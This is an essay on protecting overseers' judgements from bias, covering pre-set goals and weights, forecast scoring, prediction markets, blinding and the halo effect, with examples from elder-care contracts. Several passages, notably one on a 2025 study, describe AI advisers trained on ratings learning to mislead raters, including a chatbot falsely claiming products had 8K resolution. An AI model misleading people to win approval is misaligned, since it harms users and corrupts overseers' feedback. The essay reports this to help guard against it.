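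This suggests that a city writing its record should word each limit as a rule about what a provider does. A plan either keeps or breaks the rule "No provider may employ carers without a background check." Taken literally, "No risk to residents' privacy" would exclude every plan. The city will not take it literally, so the overseer gets to decide which plans it applies to. Privacy works better as a goal with a weight, perhaps with a limit on one specific practice.

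Giving way under questioning does not prove that a limit was foolish, since some people may give in because an interviewer seems to expect it. An old argument, which Baron and Leshner take from utilitarian philosophy, is that people should follow certain rules without exception because they are so bad at recognising real exceptions. Nearly all terrorists, for example, believe that their own case is the exception. An overseer could reasonably keep a limit for this reason while admitting that a counterexample exists.

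The argument is stronger when the proposals come from an AI system trained on the overseer's approval, because such a system may get good at describing exceptions to the limits. The overseer should therefore question the limits before opening the proposals, when the counterexamples come from people with no plan to promote.

### Setting the weights

Asking people how important each goal is does not produce usable weights. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, found that people making such judgements often ignore how much is at stake. Most officials will say that cost is important whether the plans differ by three hundred euros or three million. A goal's weight has to reflect the difference between a bad result and a good one on that goal.

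The usual solution is to compare swings, where a swing is the move from the worst to the best result on one goal. Suppose the city wants a service that delivers hot meals to older residents, and its two goals are satisfaction and cost. It expects 40% to 90% of residents to be satisfied and a meal to cost €7 to €12. These ranges set the scales, so satisfaction scores 0 at 40% and 100 at 90%, and cost scores 0 at €12 and 100 at €7.

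The overseer now imagines a service with the worst result on both goals, and says which one they would improve first if they could move only one from worst to best. Suppose they choose satisfaction. That swing from worst to best gets 100 points. They then judge the other swing to be worth about two thirds as much, so it gets 67 points. Dividing each number by the total of 167 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With five goals, the overseer compares each of the other swings with the top one in the same way.

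Under these weights, 10 more satisfied residents in every hundred are worth exactly an extra €1.50 per meal. If that price seems far too high or too low, the overseer should adjust the weights now, while nobody knows which plan will benefit.

Two proposals then arrive. The city's own kitchen would satisfy 80% of residents at €9.50 a meal, so it scores 80 for satisfaction and 50 for cost. A private caterer would satisfy 75% at €8.50, so it scores 70 on both.

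| Weight on satisfaction | Weight on cost | City kitchen | Caterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 68 | 70 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 71 | 70 |

With the recorded weights, the caterer wins by 2 points. If the overseer had chosen the weights after reading the plans, 0.7 and 0.3 would have seemed just as sensible, and the city kitchen would have won by 1 point. An overseer can therefore hide a preference by slightly changing the weights after reading the plans, and only the date on the record would reveal the change.

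The overseer should fix the ends of the scales, as well as the weights, before seeing any proposals. Suppose the overseer keeps the weights at 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.4 for cost but, after seeing both plans, sets each scale to run from the worse plan's result to the better plan's. The city kitchen now scores 100 for satisfaction and 0 for cost, while the caterer scores 0 and 100, so the city kitchen wins by 60 to 40. This choice of scales makes 5 more satisfied residents in every hundred count for more than saving a euro on every meal.

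Fixed weights can also look more exact than they are. Few people can tell whether a swing is worth 67 points or 55. The overseer can record a range along with the single figure, such as 0.55 to 0.7 for satisfaction. The two meal plans tie at a satisfaction weight of 0.67, which lies inside that range, so the recorded values don't settle the choice. The city therefore also needs to write down in advance a rule for near-ties, such as taking the cheaper plan.

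### When the list turns out to be wrong

A list written in advance will have mistakes. The one for the meal service leaves out nutrition. An adviser trained on these scores would probably propose cheap, sweet meals that residents enjoy but that make some of them ill, while its scores kept rising. To look for such gaps beforehand, the overseer can imagine that a plan scored 95 and that everyone regretted it a year later, then explain what went wrong.

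Adding every goal anyone can think of is also a mistake. Lim and Baron repeat a warning from the political scientist Robert Jervis that a policy with too many aims may achieve none of them, because it spreads its resources too thinly. Fixed weights stop the overseer from picking a convenient goal from a long list, but each new goal still leaves less weight for the others.

A measure can also fail when its goal is sound. Suppose the city uses comment cards to measure residents' satisfaction, and the adviser proposes that drivers wait at the door while residents fill them in. Scores will go up, but residents will be no happier. If the record lists the goal and the measure separately, the city can replace the cards with a telephone survey without changing the goal or its weight.

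The hardest case is a proposal that reveals a value nobody had listed. Suppose the caterer's plan includes a small camera in each refrigerator, to check that residents are eating. The overseer is appalled, but the record has nothing about cameras. The overseer may have discovered a real value, because people often cannot say what a principle means to them until they see a case. Baron and Leshner illustrate this with a 1983 survey of Americans, in which 89% said they believed in free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29% would let groups like the Nazis or the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. Some of the 60% in between may have thought that free speech does not include a right to appear on television. But an overseer who never wanted the caterer may also be using the camera as an excuse.

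The sorting question helps here too. An overseer who would object to the camera even if both services fed people equally well has found a limit or a further goal. If the city refused to add it, the city would film the inside of people's refrigerators only because nobody had listed privacy beforehand. But the city can insist that the overseer make the change openly and apply it to every proposal. The overseer first writes down the new goal or limit, its weight if it has one, and the reason. The overseer then re-scores every proposal under the new list, including those that had already lost. The city publishes the results under both the old and new lists.

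Re-scoring every proposal makes it harder to rescue a favourite. Suppose the overseer decides nutrition should count for 20% and reduces the other weights in proportion. A third plan, from a hospital kitchen, had come last.

| Plan | Score under the old list | Nutrition | Score under the new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterer | 70 | 40 | 64.0 |
| City kitchen | 68 | 60 | 66.4 |
| Hospital kitchen | 66 | 85 | 69.8 |

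If the overseer had re-scored only the two leading plans after adding nutrition, the city kitchen would have won the contract. The rule requires re-scoring all three, so the hospital wins. That result should satisfy an overseer who added nutrition for its own sake, but it doesn't help one who added it to favor the city kitchen.

The rule does not stop someone from revising the list until their preferred plan wins. A log of revisions will reveal this over time, because most of the changes will help the same provider. If the ratings also train the adviser, the developer has to re-score the old training examples under the new list or discard them. Otherwise the scoring function will learn a mixture of the two lists, and the adviser will keep earning points for meals the city has already decided it does not want.

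## Separating predictions of results from judgements of value

Even with fixed goals and weights, somebody has to estimate how many residents the contractor's plan would keep out of hospital, and an overseer who dislikes contractors can let that dislike bias the estimate. The next safeguard is to have forecasters predict the results of each proposal, have the overseer decide how much each result matters, and combine the two with a formula.

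Predictions of results and judgements of value cannot replace each other. Douglas (2009) gives the example of air pollution. Everyone may want to reduce its effects on health, but a policy will miss that goal if nobody knows which pollutants are dangerous. Even when people know that, they still have to decide how much money a cleaner city is worth.

Forecasters can dislike contractors too, so separating predictions from value judgements does not guarantee unbiased forecasts. But people can compare a forecast of hospital admissions with the actual number and hold the forecaster accountable if it was wrong, which they cannot do with an overall score of 84 out of 100.

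### The Denver police bullets

The best-known use of this method settled a dispute about ammunition. In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullet, which it considered too weak to stop a wounded person from firing back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. Supporters said it would stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. A proposed law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

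The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman intervened in a dispute over police bullets and published their account in 1976. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) retells the case. Because both sides were arguing for or against particular bullets, they did not separate the question of what a police bullet should achieve from the question of what each bullet does. Politicians were judging ballistics, which they did poorly, while ballistics experts were making policy decisions.

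Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered to them, and arrived at three:

- stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire
- the probability of serious injury
- the probability of harm to bystanders

Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each effect, without having to say which one the police should use. Separately, officials and members of the public judged imaginary bullets that differed only in their three ratings. From those judgements the researchers worked out how much weight each person gave to each effect. The weights differed, and the policymakers could not agree on a single set, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones:

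*overall score = ⅓ × stopping effectiveness + ⅓ × safety from serious injury + ⅓ × safety of bystanders*

The formula picked a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the police chief's choice. The City Council and all the other parties accepted the formula's bullet, and the police adopted it.

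According to the experts' ratings, serious injury and danger to bystanders depend mostly on how deeply a bullet penetrates, whereas stopping effectiveness depends mostly on the width of the entry wound. A bullet could therefore stop people better without hurting them more or putting bystanders in more danger. People in the public debate had assumed that a bullet which stops people better must also hurt them more. Invented scores, on which higher is always better, illustrate how much of the dispute this finding resolves.

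| Bullet | Stopping effectiveness | Safety from serious injury | Safety of bystanders | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard round-nosed | 35 | 55 | 55 | 48 |
| Police chief's choice | 80 | 35 | 35 | 50 |
| Third bullet | 65 | 60 | 60 | 62 |

No set of weights makes the standard bullet a better choice than the third one, because the third is better in every respect. The chief's choice beats the third bullet only for someone who gives stopping effectiveness more than 62.5% of the weight. People with different values can therefore agree on the third bullet, and anyone who still prefers the chief's choice can see how much weight they would have to give stopping effectiveness. In the real case, Dawes notes, all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weighting rule would have chosen one of those eight. The experts' ratings had ruled out the rest before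 anyone discussed weights.

Weighting the three goals equally favored avoiding harm. The ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so the formula came close to counting one effect twice and gave avoiding harm about two thirds of the total weight. With the invented scores, the third bullet would still rank first if stopping effectiveness counted for half. If the scores were closer, the double counting could change the result, so a city should look for overlapping goals when it writes its list.

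Denver is also a single case, and the researchers who reported it had also intervened in it. The council's acceptance is evidence that the method can end a dispute, but it isn't evidence that the new bullet hurt fewer people.

### Leaving the addition to a formula

Once the forecasts and the weights exist, the overseer can combine them with a formula or read both and form an overall impression. Dawes collected evidence favouring the formula. In one study of graduate admissions, the faculty's later ratings of students correlated 0.4 with a simple formula's scores and 0.2 with the admissions committee's judgements. In a study of 29 trained clinicians making diagnoses, only five did better than a formula that gave every item equal weight, and none did better than a formula with the best weights. These are prediction tasks, in which later events show who was right. Judgements of what matters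 can't be tested this way, but a formula at least applies the same weights to the contractor's plan as to the city's.

Dawes also argued that the exact weights often matter little. Suppose two qualities are unrelated across a set of proposals, and one overseer weights the first twice as heavily as the second while another does the reverse. Their totals will still have a correlation of 0.80, so the overseers will mostly favour the same proposals.

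Dawes adds the condition that the qualities must not be negatively correlated. If the correlation between the two qualities is −0.8, the correlation between the two overseers' totals falls to zero. This condition often fails among proposals that reach a final round, because those that were bad on every goal have already dropped out and the rest gain on one goal by giving up another. Rough weights are good enough to discard the weak plans, but the choice between the last two or three may depend entirely on the weights.

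### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Denver had ballistics experts whose ratings everyone was willing to accept. In a dispute about elder care, the contractors' association and the public-sector union would each bring its own experts, and the city would have to decide whom to believe. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed leaving that decision to a betting market. *Futarchy* describes a system in which elected representatives define and measure national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A policy becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise welfare. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as combining a system for aggregating values with one for aggregating information, and said he wanted to reform only the second. Futarchy could lead to extreme socialism or to a minimal state, depending on what voters ask for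 and what speculators think would achieve it.

For elder care, the market would work like this.

1. The city defines an index of residents' health and independence, from 0 to 100, which an auditor will measure after two years.
2. It opens two markets, in which a contract pays €1 for each point on the index. Bets in one market stand only if the city hires the contractor, and bets in the other stand only if it uses its own staff.
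3. People trade. Someone who expects the contractor to achieve 80 will gladly buy at €76, and such purchases push the price up.
4. On a date announced in advance, the city compares the prices. If the contractor's stands at €79 and the city staff's at €74, it hires the contractor.
5. The city cancels every trade in the other market and returns the money. Hanson calls these "called-off bets".
6. Two years later the auditor measures the index. If it is 81, someone who bought at €76 makes €5.

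A trader who hates outsourcing can still bet against the contractor, but if the hatred distorts the forecast, better-informed traders will bet the other way and win the money. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) argues that people who know they lack expertise stay out of such markets, and that those who don't know it lose money until they leave. He notes that racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racetrack experts, orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and betting markets beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. He concedes some flaws, such as biased odds on long shots when trading is expensive, and works through thirty-three design issues.

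All of those successes are forecasts of events that the forecasts don't affect. A conditional market must estimate what a decision would cause, which is harder.

### When prices reflect the reason for a decision

A conditional price estimates how residents will fare if the city hires the contractor. The city wants to know the effect of hiring the contractor on how residents fare, which can be different. Suppose that in another city the contractor would do 4 points worse than municipal staff whatever happens. The city's finances are equally likely to be sound or poor, and residents do much better when finances are sound. The council knows which is the case, but the traders don't. The council prefers to hire contractors when it has money for their fees.

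| City's finances | Index with the contractor | Index with city staff | Chance that the council hires the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 76 | 80 | 80% |
| Poor | 56 | 60 | 20% |

A sensible trader reasons that if bets on the contractor stand, the finances are probably sound. The fair price is then 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 56, or €72. Likewise, the fair price for city staff is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60, or €64. Without any trader making a mistake, the contractor is priced 8 points higher than city staff, although it is 4 points worse.

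The example depends on the council having private information and some freedom to ignore the prices. If the council had to follow the prices, and the traders knew everything it knew, this distortion would disappear. But the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025) that binding the decision to the prices is not enough, because news will arrive between an early bet and the decision. An early trader knows that the contractor will win only if the later news favours it, and so should bid based on how the plan would look in those cases, not how it looks now.

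One reply is to make some decisions at random. The city announces that it will toss a coin in one case out of ten, and that only bets on those cases will stand. Hiring the contractor then carries no information about the finances, so the fair prices become €66 and €70, and the gap of 4 points is the true one. The city must cancel the other bets because, if all bets stood, the prices would be €71.40 and €64.60, and the contractor would still look better.

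A coin toss picks the worse plan half the time, and because the city cancels nine bets in ten, traders have much less reason to do research. A coin toss is also hard to defend for a decision that the city makes only once or cannot reverse. A city with many districts could toss a coin for each one, but that would be a randomised trial, which would answer the question without a market. The market would only add an estimate two years before the trial ends.

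Hanson's manifesto describes futarchy as untried, and the trials since then have mostly involved cryptocurrency organisations. MetaDAO, an online organisation that began using conditional markets in 2023, adopts a proposal when traders value its token more highly if the proposal passes than if it fails. In 2025 Optimism, a blockchain network, ran a play-money experiment in which people forecast how much money various projects would attract if they received a grant, and it funded the projects with the highest forecasts. The forecasts turned out far too high. Inflated forecasts can still rank projects correctly, because a ranking depends only on the differences between projects, but similar errors could mislead a city that wants to know whether a service is worth its price. Both organisations also chose goals that they could measure online within months, and elder care has no such measure.

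### Scoring the forecasters

A city can get much of the benefit without a market by asking named forecasters for probabilities and scoring them once the results are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

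Suppose five towns hire contractors to look after older residents. Two forecasters give the probability that hospital admissions in each town will fall by at least a fifth within two years.

| Town | Did admissions fall by a fifth? | Forecaster A | A's score | Forecaster B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
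| 4 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 5 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average | 60% yes | 62% | 0.078 | 36% | 0.164 |

B's score is better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%, so B knows something about which towns will do well. But B's forecasts average 36%, while the contractors succeeded in 60% of the towns. This pessimism is visible only in the whole record, because B looks like the wiser forecaster in the two towns where the contractors failed. Five towns are also too few to tell the pessimism from chance.

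Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes that success is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 90% to help a favourite, or 50% to be cautious, gives a worse expected score of 0.25. Whether the city should pay forecasters for accuracy is part of the question of how to hold overseers to account, but even without payment, publishing the scores puts forecasters' reputations at stake.

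Only claims that could be shown to be false can be scored. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, observes that an adversary may find it useful to state factual claims in terms that make them hard to evaluate, and that it is also difficult to show the absence of an effect. A forecast that "contractors will cut the average visit below 25 minutes within a year" can be given a Brier score after twelve months, but the claim that "contractors put profit before care" can't be scored this way.

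A more serious gap is that only the plan the city adopts produces a result. If B says the contractor has a 5% chance of success and the city believes it, the city uses its own staff and B's forecast is never scored. A forecaster with a strong attachment can therefore exaggerate the dangers of a disliked plan at no risk, as long as the exaggeration is large enough to stop it. Random choices close this gap too, because any plan then has some chance of going ahead. If the city won't accept random choices, forecasts about similar services in other towns are the next best check.

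### Giving an AI adviser feedback after the results

This gap is usually worse when training an AI adviser, because people rate the advice before anyone has seen its results. Raters have to predict how the advice will turn out, and much of their information comes from the adviser, so training reinforces whatever makes them expect a good result.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They trained small language models to advise people on shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses. In the shopping task, a customer wanted something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer could learn them only by asking. A choice was worth −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed and 0 if the customer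 bought nothing. If the product met the need, the value was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

When ratings were collected right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of their choices fell below zero. One model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the other version, another language model simulated the customer's decision and its result, and the evaluator gave a rating only after seeing both. Satisfaction and true value both rose in this version.

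Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot can't improve the simulated result by raising the customer's hopes, though it will still learn some wrong lessons from the simulation's errors.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two shopping chatbots. Participants gave one rating after deciding what to buy and another after learning whether the product met their requirements.

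| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the result, people liked the two chatbots about equally. A developer looking only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave good advice.

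These are large differences, but the task was easy for the method. Language models supplied the ratings used in training, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a plain fact. Simulating two years of elder care means guessing at staff turnover, falls and loneliness. If the simulator has learned a bias towards predicting that contractors neglect people, that bias will affect every simulated result. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

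Knowing the results also corrects only the overseer's predictions. An overseer who learns that the contractor's residents stayed healthy may still re-rank the goals to favour the city plan. The feedback should therefore combine the results on the city's recorded measures with the recorded weights, rather than rely on a fresh impression of how things went.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Seeing the result can correct a judgement, but it can also distort it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions made under uncertainty. In one case, a surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that the man died. Both groups had the same information about the risks as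 the surgeon, yet people rated the decision as better when the patient lived. When asked, most said that the outcome should not affect the rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2023 and found the effect again.

Hindsight bias is a related error, in which people who know what happened overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 using accounts of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told how the war ended thought that outcome had been more likely than readers who weren't told, even when asked to ignore what they knew. An overseer with this bias will believe that a contractor's failure was foreseeable and that the adviser should have foreseen it. A dated forecast is a good defence because it shows what people thought at the time.

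Luck, like the noise in ratings, averages out over many results, so an adviser trained on thousands of outcomes will learn roughly which plans work. This fails in at least two situations. First, an overseer may treat a contractor's bad luck as proof of incompetence and the city's bad luck as misfortune, which turns luck into a systematic error. Second, rare disasters may not appear in the results. If fifty cities adopt a cheaper plan that has a 1% chance of a fatal failure, there is a 61% chance that none of them has one, and feedback from all fifty would then favour the cheaper plan.

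Results are therefore useful for scoring forecasters over a long series, but they are a poor way to grade one decision. An overseer should instead ask whether the forecasts were reasonable given what people knew, whether the city applied its own weights, and whether it chose the plan with the best expected score. If so, the decision was good even if the contractor went bankrupt.

### Values inside the predictions

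The division of labour assumes that forecasters can do their part without making value judgements, which many philosophers of science deny. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* recounts that philosophers in the 1930s and 1940s had hoped to keep values out of how scientists justify their claims, even if values influenced how they came up with them. In the following decades, several critics argued that this was impossible.

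Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Earlier arguments had instead pointed out that scientists choose their problems according to what they care about, and that they have predilections like anyone else.

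The argument applies to a forecaster who has to tell the city whether a service is safe. If wrongly calling it safe would do nine times as much harm as wrongly calling it unsafe, the forecaster should say "safe" only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 90%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. Two forecasters with the same evidence and the same beliefs about the service's safety can therefore give opposite verdicts because they disagree about how harmful each mistake would be.

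The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The forecaster says "85%", and the city decides whether 85% is enough. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that the scientist must still accept the claim that the probability is 85%. Heather Douglas has since added that values enter earlier, when researchers choose a method, classify their data and interpret their results. In one of her examples, groups of pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Someone has to decide how to classify a borderline slide, and a rule such as "when in doubt, call it a tumour" makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely.

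Another reply, from the philosopher Gregor Betz, is that scientists can make their claims conditional by saying what is true *if* one accepts certain values. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, notes that philosophers dispute whether scientists can do this, and argues that researchers who study how to align AI systems with human goals currently do not. The terms they use in their central claims contain value judgements. For example, anyone who says that a training method makes a model more helpful takes a position on whether a short answer that users enjoy is more helpful than a long one that serves them better. None of the abstracts of the experimental studies that Dung surveys identifies such an assumption as ethical.

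Terms used in elder care can also be ambiguous. "Independence" might mean living at home or making one's own decisions, and someone who chooses to move into a care home is independent only in the second sense. A forecaster who picks one of these meanings without consulting the overseer is making part of the value judgement that the overseer is supposed to make.

No forecast is free of values, as the objection says, but hidden values cause most of the damage. The city can define its terms in the record, ask for probabilities instead of verdicts, and set the threshold itself. Forecasters can list the borderline choices that remain and report the result both ways. Suppose the contractor scores 77 and the city staff 73 if a voluntary move into a care home counts as a loss of independence, and 81 and 75 if it doesn't. The contractor wins either way, so nobody needs to settle the question. If the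 order changed, the overseer would have to make that value judgement.

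## Hiding irrelevant details and scoring each goal separately

Once the city has fixed its goals and weights, an overseer still has to score the two elder-care plans. If the overseer knows which plan uses the city's own staff, they may give it a few extra points on every goal. Blinding reduces this risk by hiding details that should not affect the judgement, such as who would deliver the service. The overseer also scores each goal separately, so that a good impression on one goal does not raise the score on the next.

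### Rewriting a proposal so that the provider does not show

Some details are easier to hide than others.

| Detail | Original wording | Blind wording | What may still reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | "Our department's 2019 pilot cut falls by 12%" | "A 2019 pilot cut falls by 12%" | A pilot that everyone at the town hall remembers |
| Sector | "The company will employ 40 carers" | "The provider will employ 40 carers" | A profit margin or a municipal pension in the budget |
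| Ideological label | "A community alternative to privatised care" | Nothing, because the phrase describes no result | The same slogan in a chapter title |
| Method | "Floor sensors call a nurse" | "A nurse learns of a fall within 5 minutes" | A cost that only sensors would explain |

The method is the hardest detail to hide, because an overseer often needs to know how a plan works to judge whether it will succeed. The usual solution is to describe only what the method does for residents. If that doesn't give the overseer enough information to judge the plan, the method has to stay visible.

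NASA has used blind review for some of its research grants since 2020, and made it the default in 2025. Its *Dual Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)* tells applicants to write "previous work" instead of "our previous work", to number their references, and to leave out names, logos and gendered pronouns. It also lists common slips, such as a name in the file's properties, the starting point of a trip in the travel budget, or a black rectangle that covers a name without deleting it. NASA doesn't expect perfect anonymity, but it expects most of the benefit to come from the style of writing, which keeps reviewers' attention on the work rather than the people.

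When an AI adviser drafts the plans, someone else should rewrite them, because an adviser trained on ratings may learn to hint at a popular provider. Giving every plan the same headings and about the same length removes many such hints. A second person should then check that the new version kept every number and caveat, especially if a language model did the rewriting.

### Who keeps the originals

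The unblinded copies should go to someone who does not score, such as the council's clerk. At NASA, the official who runs a grant programme knows the applicants' names and uses them to check for conflicts of interest. A reviewer who recognises a team tells that official and not the other reviewers. Another official, who does not judge the science, sits in on the panel's discussion and can stop it if the reviewers start speculating about who the applicants are.

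The clerk can also check whether the blinding worked. After handing in their scores, but before learning anything more, each overseer guesses the provider and points to the passage behind the guess. With two possible providers, about half the guesses would be right by chance. If the overseers are right in 28 out of 40 readings, identifying details have probably leaked, because chance would produce a result that good less than 1% of the time.

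Wrong guesses also matter, because an overseer who mistakes the contractor's plan for the city's may add the 10 points to the contractor's score. A correct guess does not prove that the plan leaked its source. An overseer who believes that city services are better will guess that the better plan is the city's, and will be right whenever it is. The passages overseers point to help the clerk tell whether a guess came from a leaked detail or a hunch.

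In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2018), Le Goues, Brun and colleagues studied reviewers' guesses about who wrote the papers at three software conferences. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess about an author. A city choosing between two providers should expect its evaluators to guess correctly more often, because a conference has hundreds of possible authors.

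### What blinding has changed

The most convincing studies show the same work to people who can see the names and people who can't. *Reviewer Bias in Single- Versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) did this at a computer science conference, where each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6 for papers by a famous author and 2.1 for papers from a top company. It made no significant difference to papers by women. Blinding can remove only a bias that the reviewers have, as the Danish councillors did. Their views on public provision stopped affecting their judgments when they saw the suppliers only as A and B.

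NASA compared about 4,500 proposals reviewed before blinding with about 1,000 reviewed after it, in three grant programmes. Success rates hardly changed for research universities and for applicants outside academia, but more than doubled for small colleges and other institutions that rarely win NASA grants. NASA says this increase is too large to be explained by chance in a small sample, but a comparison over time can't rule out other causes, such as better proposals from those colleges. The results also don't show that the newly successful projects produced better science. Of the 835 reviewers who filled in a questionnaire, 80% thought blinding had improved the review, which is encouraging but only their opinion.

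Blinding can also do harm. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a French experiment with about a thousand firms. Those that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview candidates from immigrant families or poor neighbourhoods. The firms had volunteered, and the researchers think many had been making allowances for such candidates, for example by overlooking a gap in employment. Anonymous résumés prevented them from doing so. In a 2017 trial by the Australian government's behavioural economics team, public servants were about 3% more likely to shortlist a woman when they could see that she was one, so hiding the names would have slightly reduced women's chances.

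A city should therefore find out which way its overseers are biased before it assumes that blinding will help the contractor. If they have been scoring small local charities leniently, and the city approves, blinding will stop this. A city that wants to favour small charities should declare that as a goal and give it a weight.

AI judges may need less blinding to some details. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested how an expert witness's credentials affect the rated likelihood of a death sentence on a scale from 1 to 10. The credentials had shifted human participants' ratings by 1.5 points, but they shifted those of the most affected model, ChatGPT 5 Thinking, by only 0.6. The models were still unreliable, since a single model's ratings could range from 3 to 9. The small effect of credentials also does not show that words like "private" and "public"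 have little effect.

### When hiding a detail is dangerous

Blinding hides some evidence. If this contractor has missed many visits in other towns, an overseer who doesn't know that will overrate its plan. The city can hide the name but keep the evidence by writing that "the provider completed 91% of planned visits under its last three contracts".

Other details concern safety, the law or a declared limit, and somebody has to see those in full. "Residents have fewer falls at night" is a good blind description of a result, but the method might be locking bedroom doors. Hiding a provider's identity could also hide the fact that it lost its licence after a death. CoARA's *Double blind peer-review*, a guide from a coalition of research organisations, warns that funders may be unable to verify an applicant's information while the applicant stays anonymous.

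NASA handles this by reviewing in two stages. Reviewers first rate the anonymous proposals. For those that score well enough to have a chance, they then receive a separate document about the team and its equipment. They classify each team as uniquely qualified, qualified or not qualified, and must justify either of the extreme verdicts in writing. They cannot change their original rating. NASA can make the second stage much more thorough for projects that build flight hardware, where a good idea is of little use without the right facilities.

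A city could adapt the method as follows.

1. The clerk checks for conflicts of interest, gives each plan a code, and has it rewritten and checked.
2. The overseers score the blind copies on each goal, make their guesses and sign their scores.
3. The clerk applies the recorded weights and locks the totals.
4. The clerk releases the originals of the plans that could still win.
5. A lawyer and a safety inspector check each of these plans against the law and the declared limits, and record a pass or a fail with the evidence.
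6. The highest-scoring plan that passes wins.

Without blinding, the city would drop plans that break a limit before scoring anything. Blinded overseers may waste time scoring a plan that is later dropped, but they score it without knowing whose it is. The clerk can still reject a plan at the start if it obviously breaks a limit.

Suppose the elder-care plans go through this procedure as Plan K and Plan M, and score 80 and 74. The originals show that K is the contractor's and that it leaves night visits to another firm, which doesn't check its carers' backgrounds. This violates one of the city's limits, so K fails despite its 6-point lead. If the rules give every finalist a week to correct a breach, the contractor can promise background checks and win, as long as the change doesn't affect the results the overseers scored.

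An overseer who now says "I would have scored K lower if I had known" cannot change the score. If the objection is to something the city forgot to value, the overseer can propose a new goal, which then applies to both plans. Attachment can still affect step 5, where a hostile inspector may read a limit strictly for the contractor and loosely for the city. Wording limits as plain rules about what a provider does makes this harder, as does asking both providers for the same documents.

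### The halo effect

An overseer who doesn't know who wrote a plan may still judge it too favourably. A charming opening chapter can make the figures in the next one look better. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of individual qualities.

In a weak form of the halo effect, people only guess at what they don't know, as when they assume that a pleasant person is also honest. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, tested whether it also changes judgements of things that people can see and hear. They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with an accent. In one version he was warm and respectful of his students, and in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

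The students liked the lecturer much more in the warm version than in the cold one (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale), as the researchers had intended. But most who saw the warm version also found his looks appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same man's looks irritating. The two groups were divided in the same way over his mannerisms. About half of those who saw the warm version liked his accent, compared with very few of those who saw the cold version.

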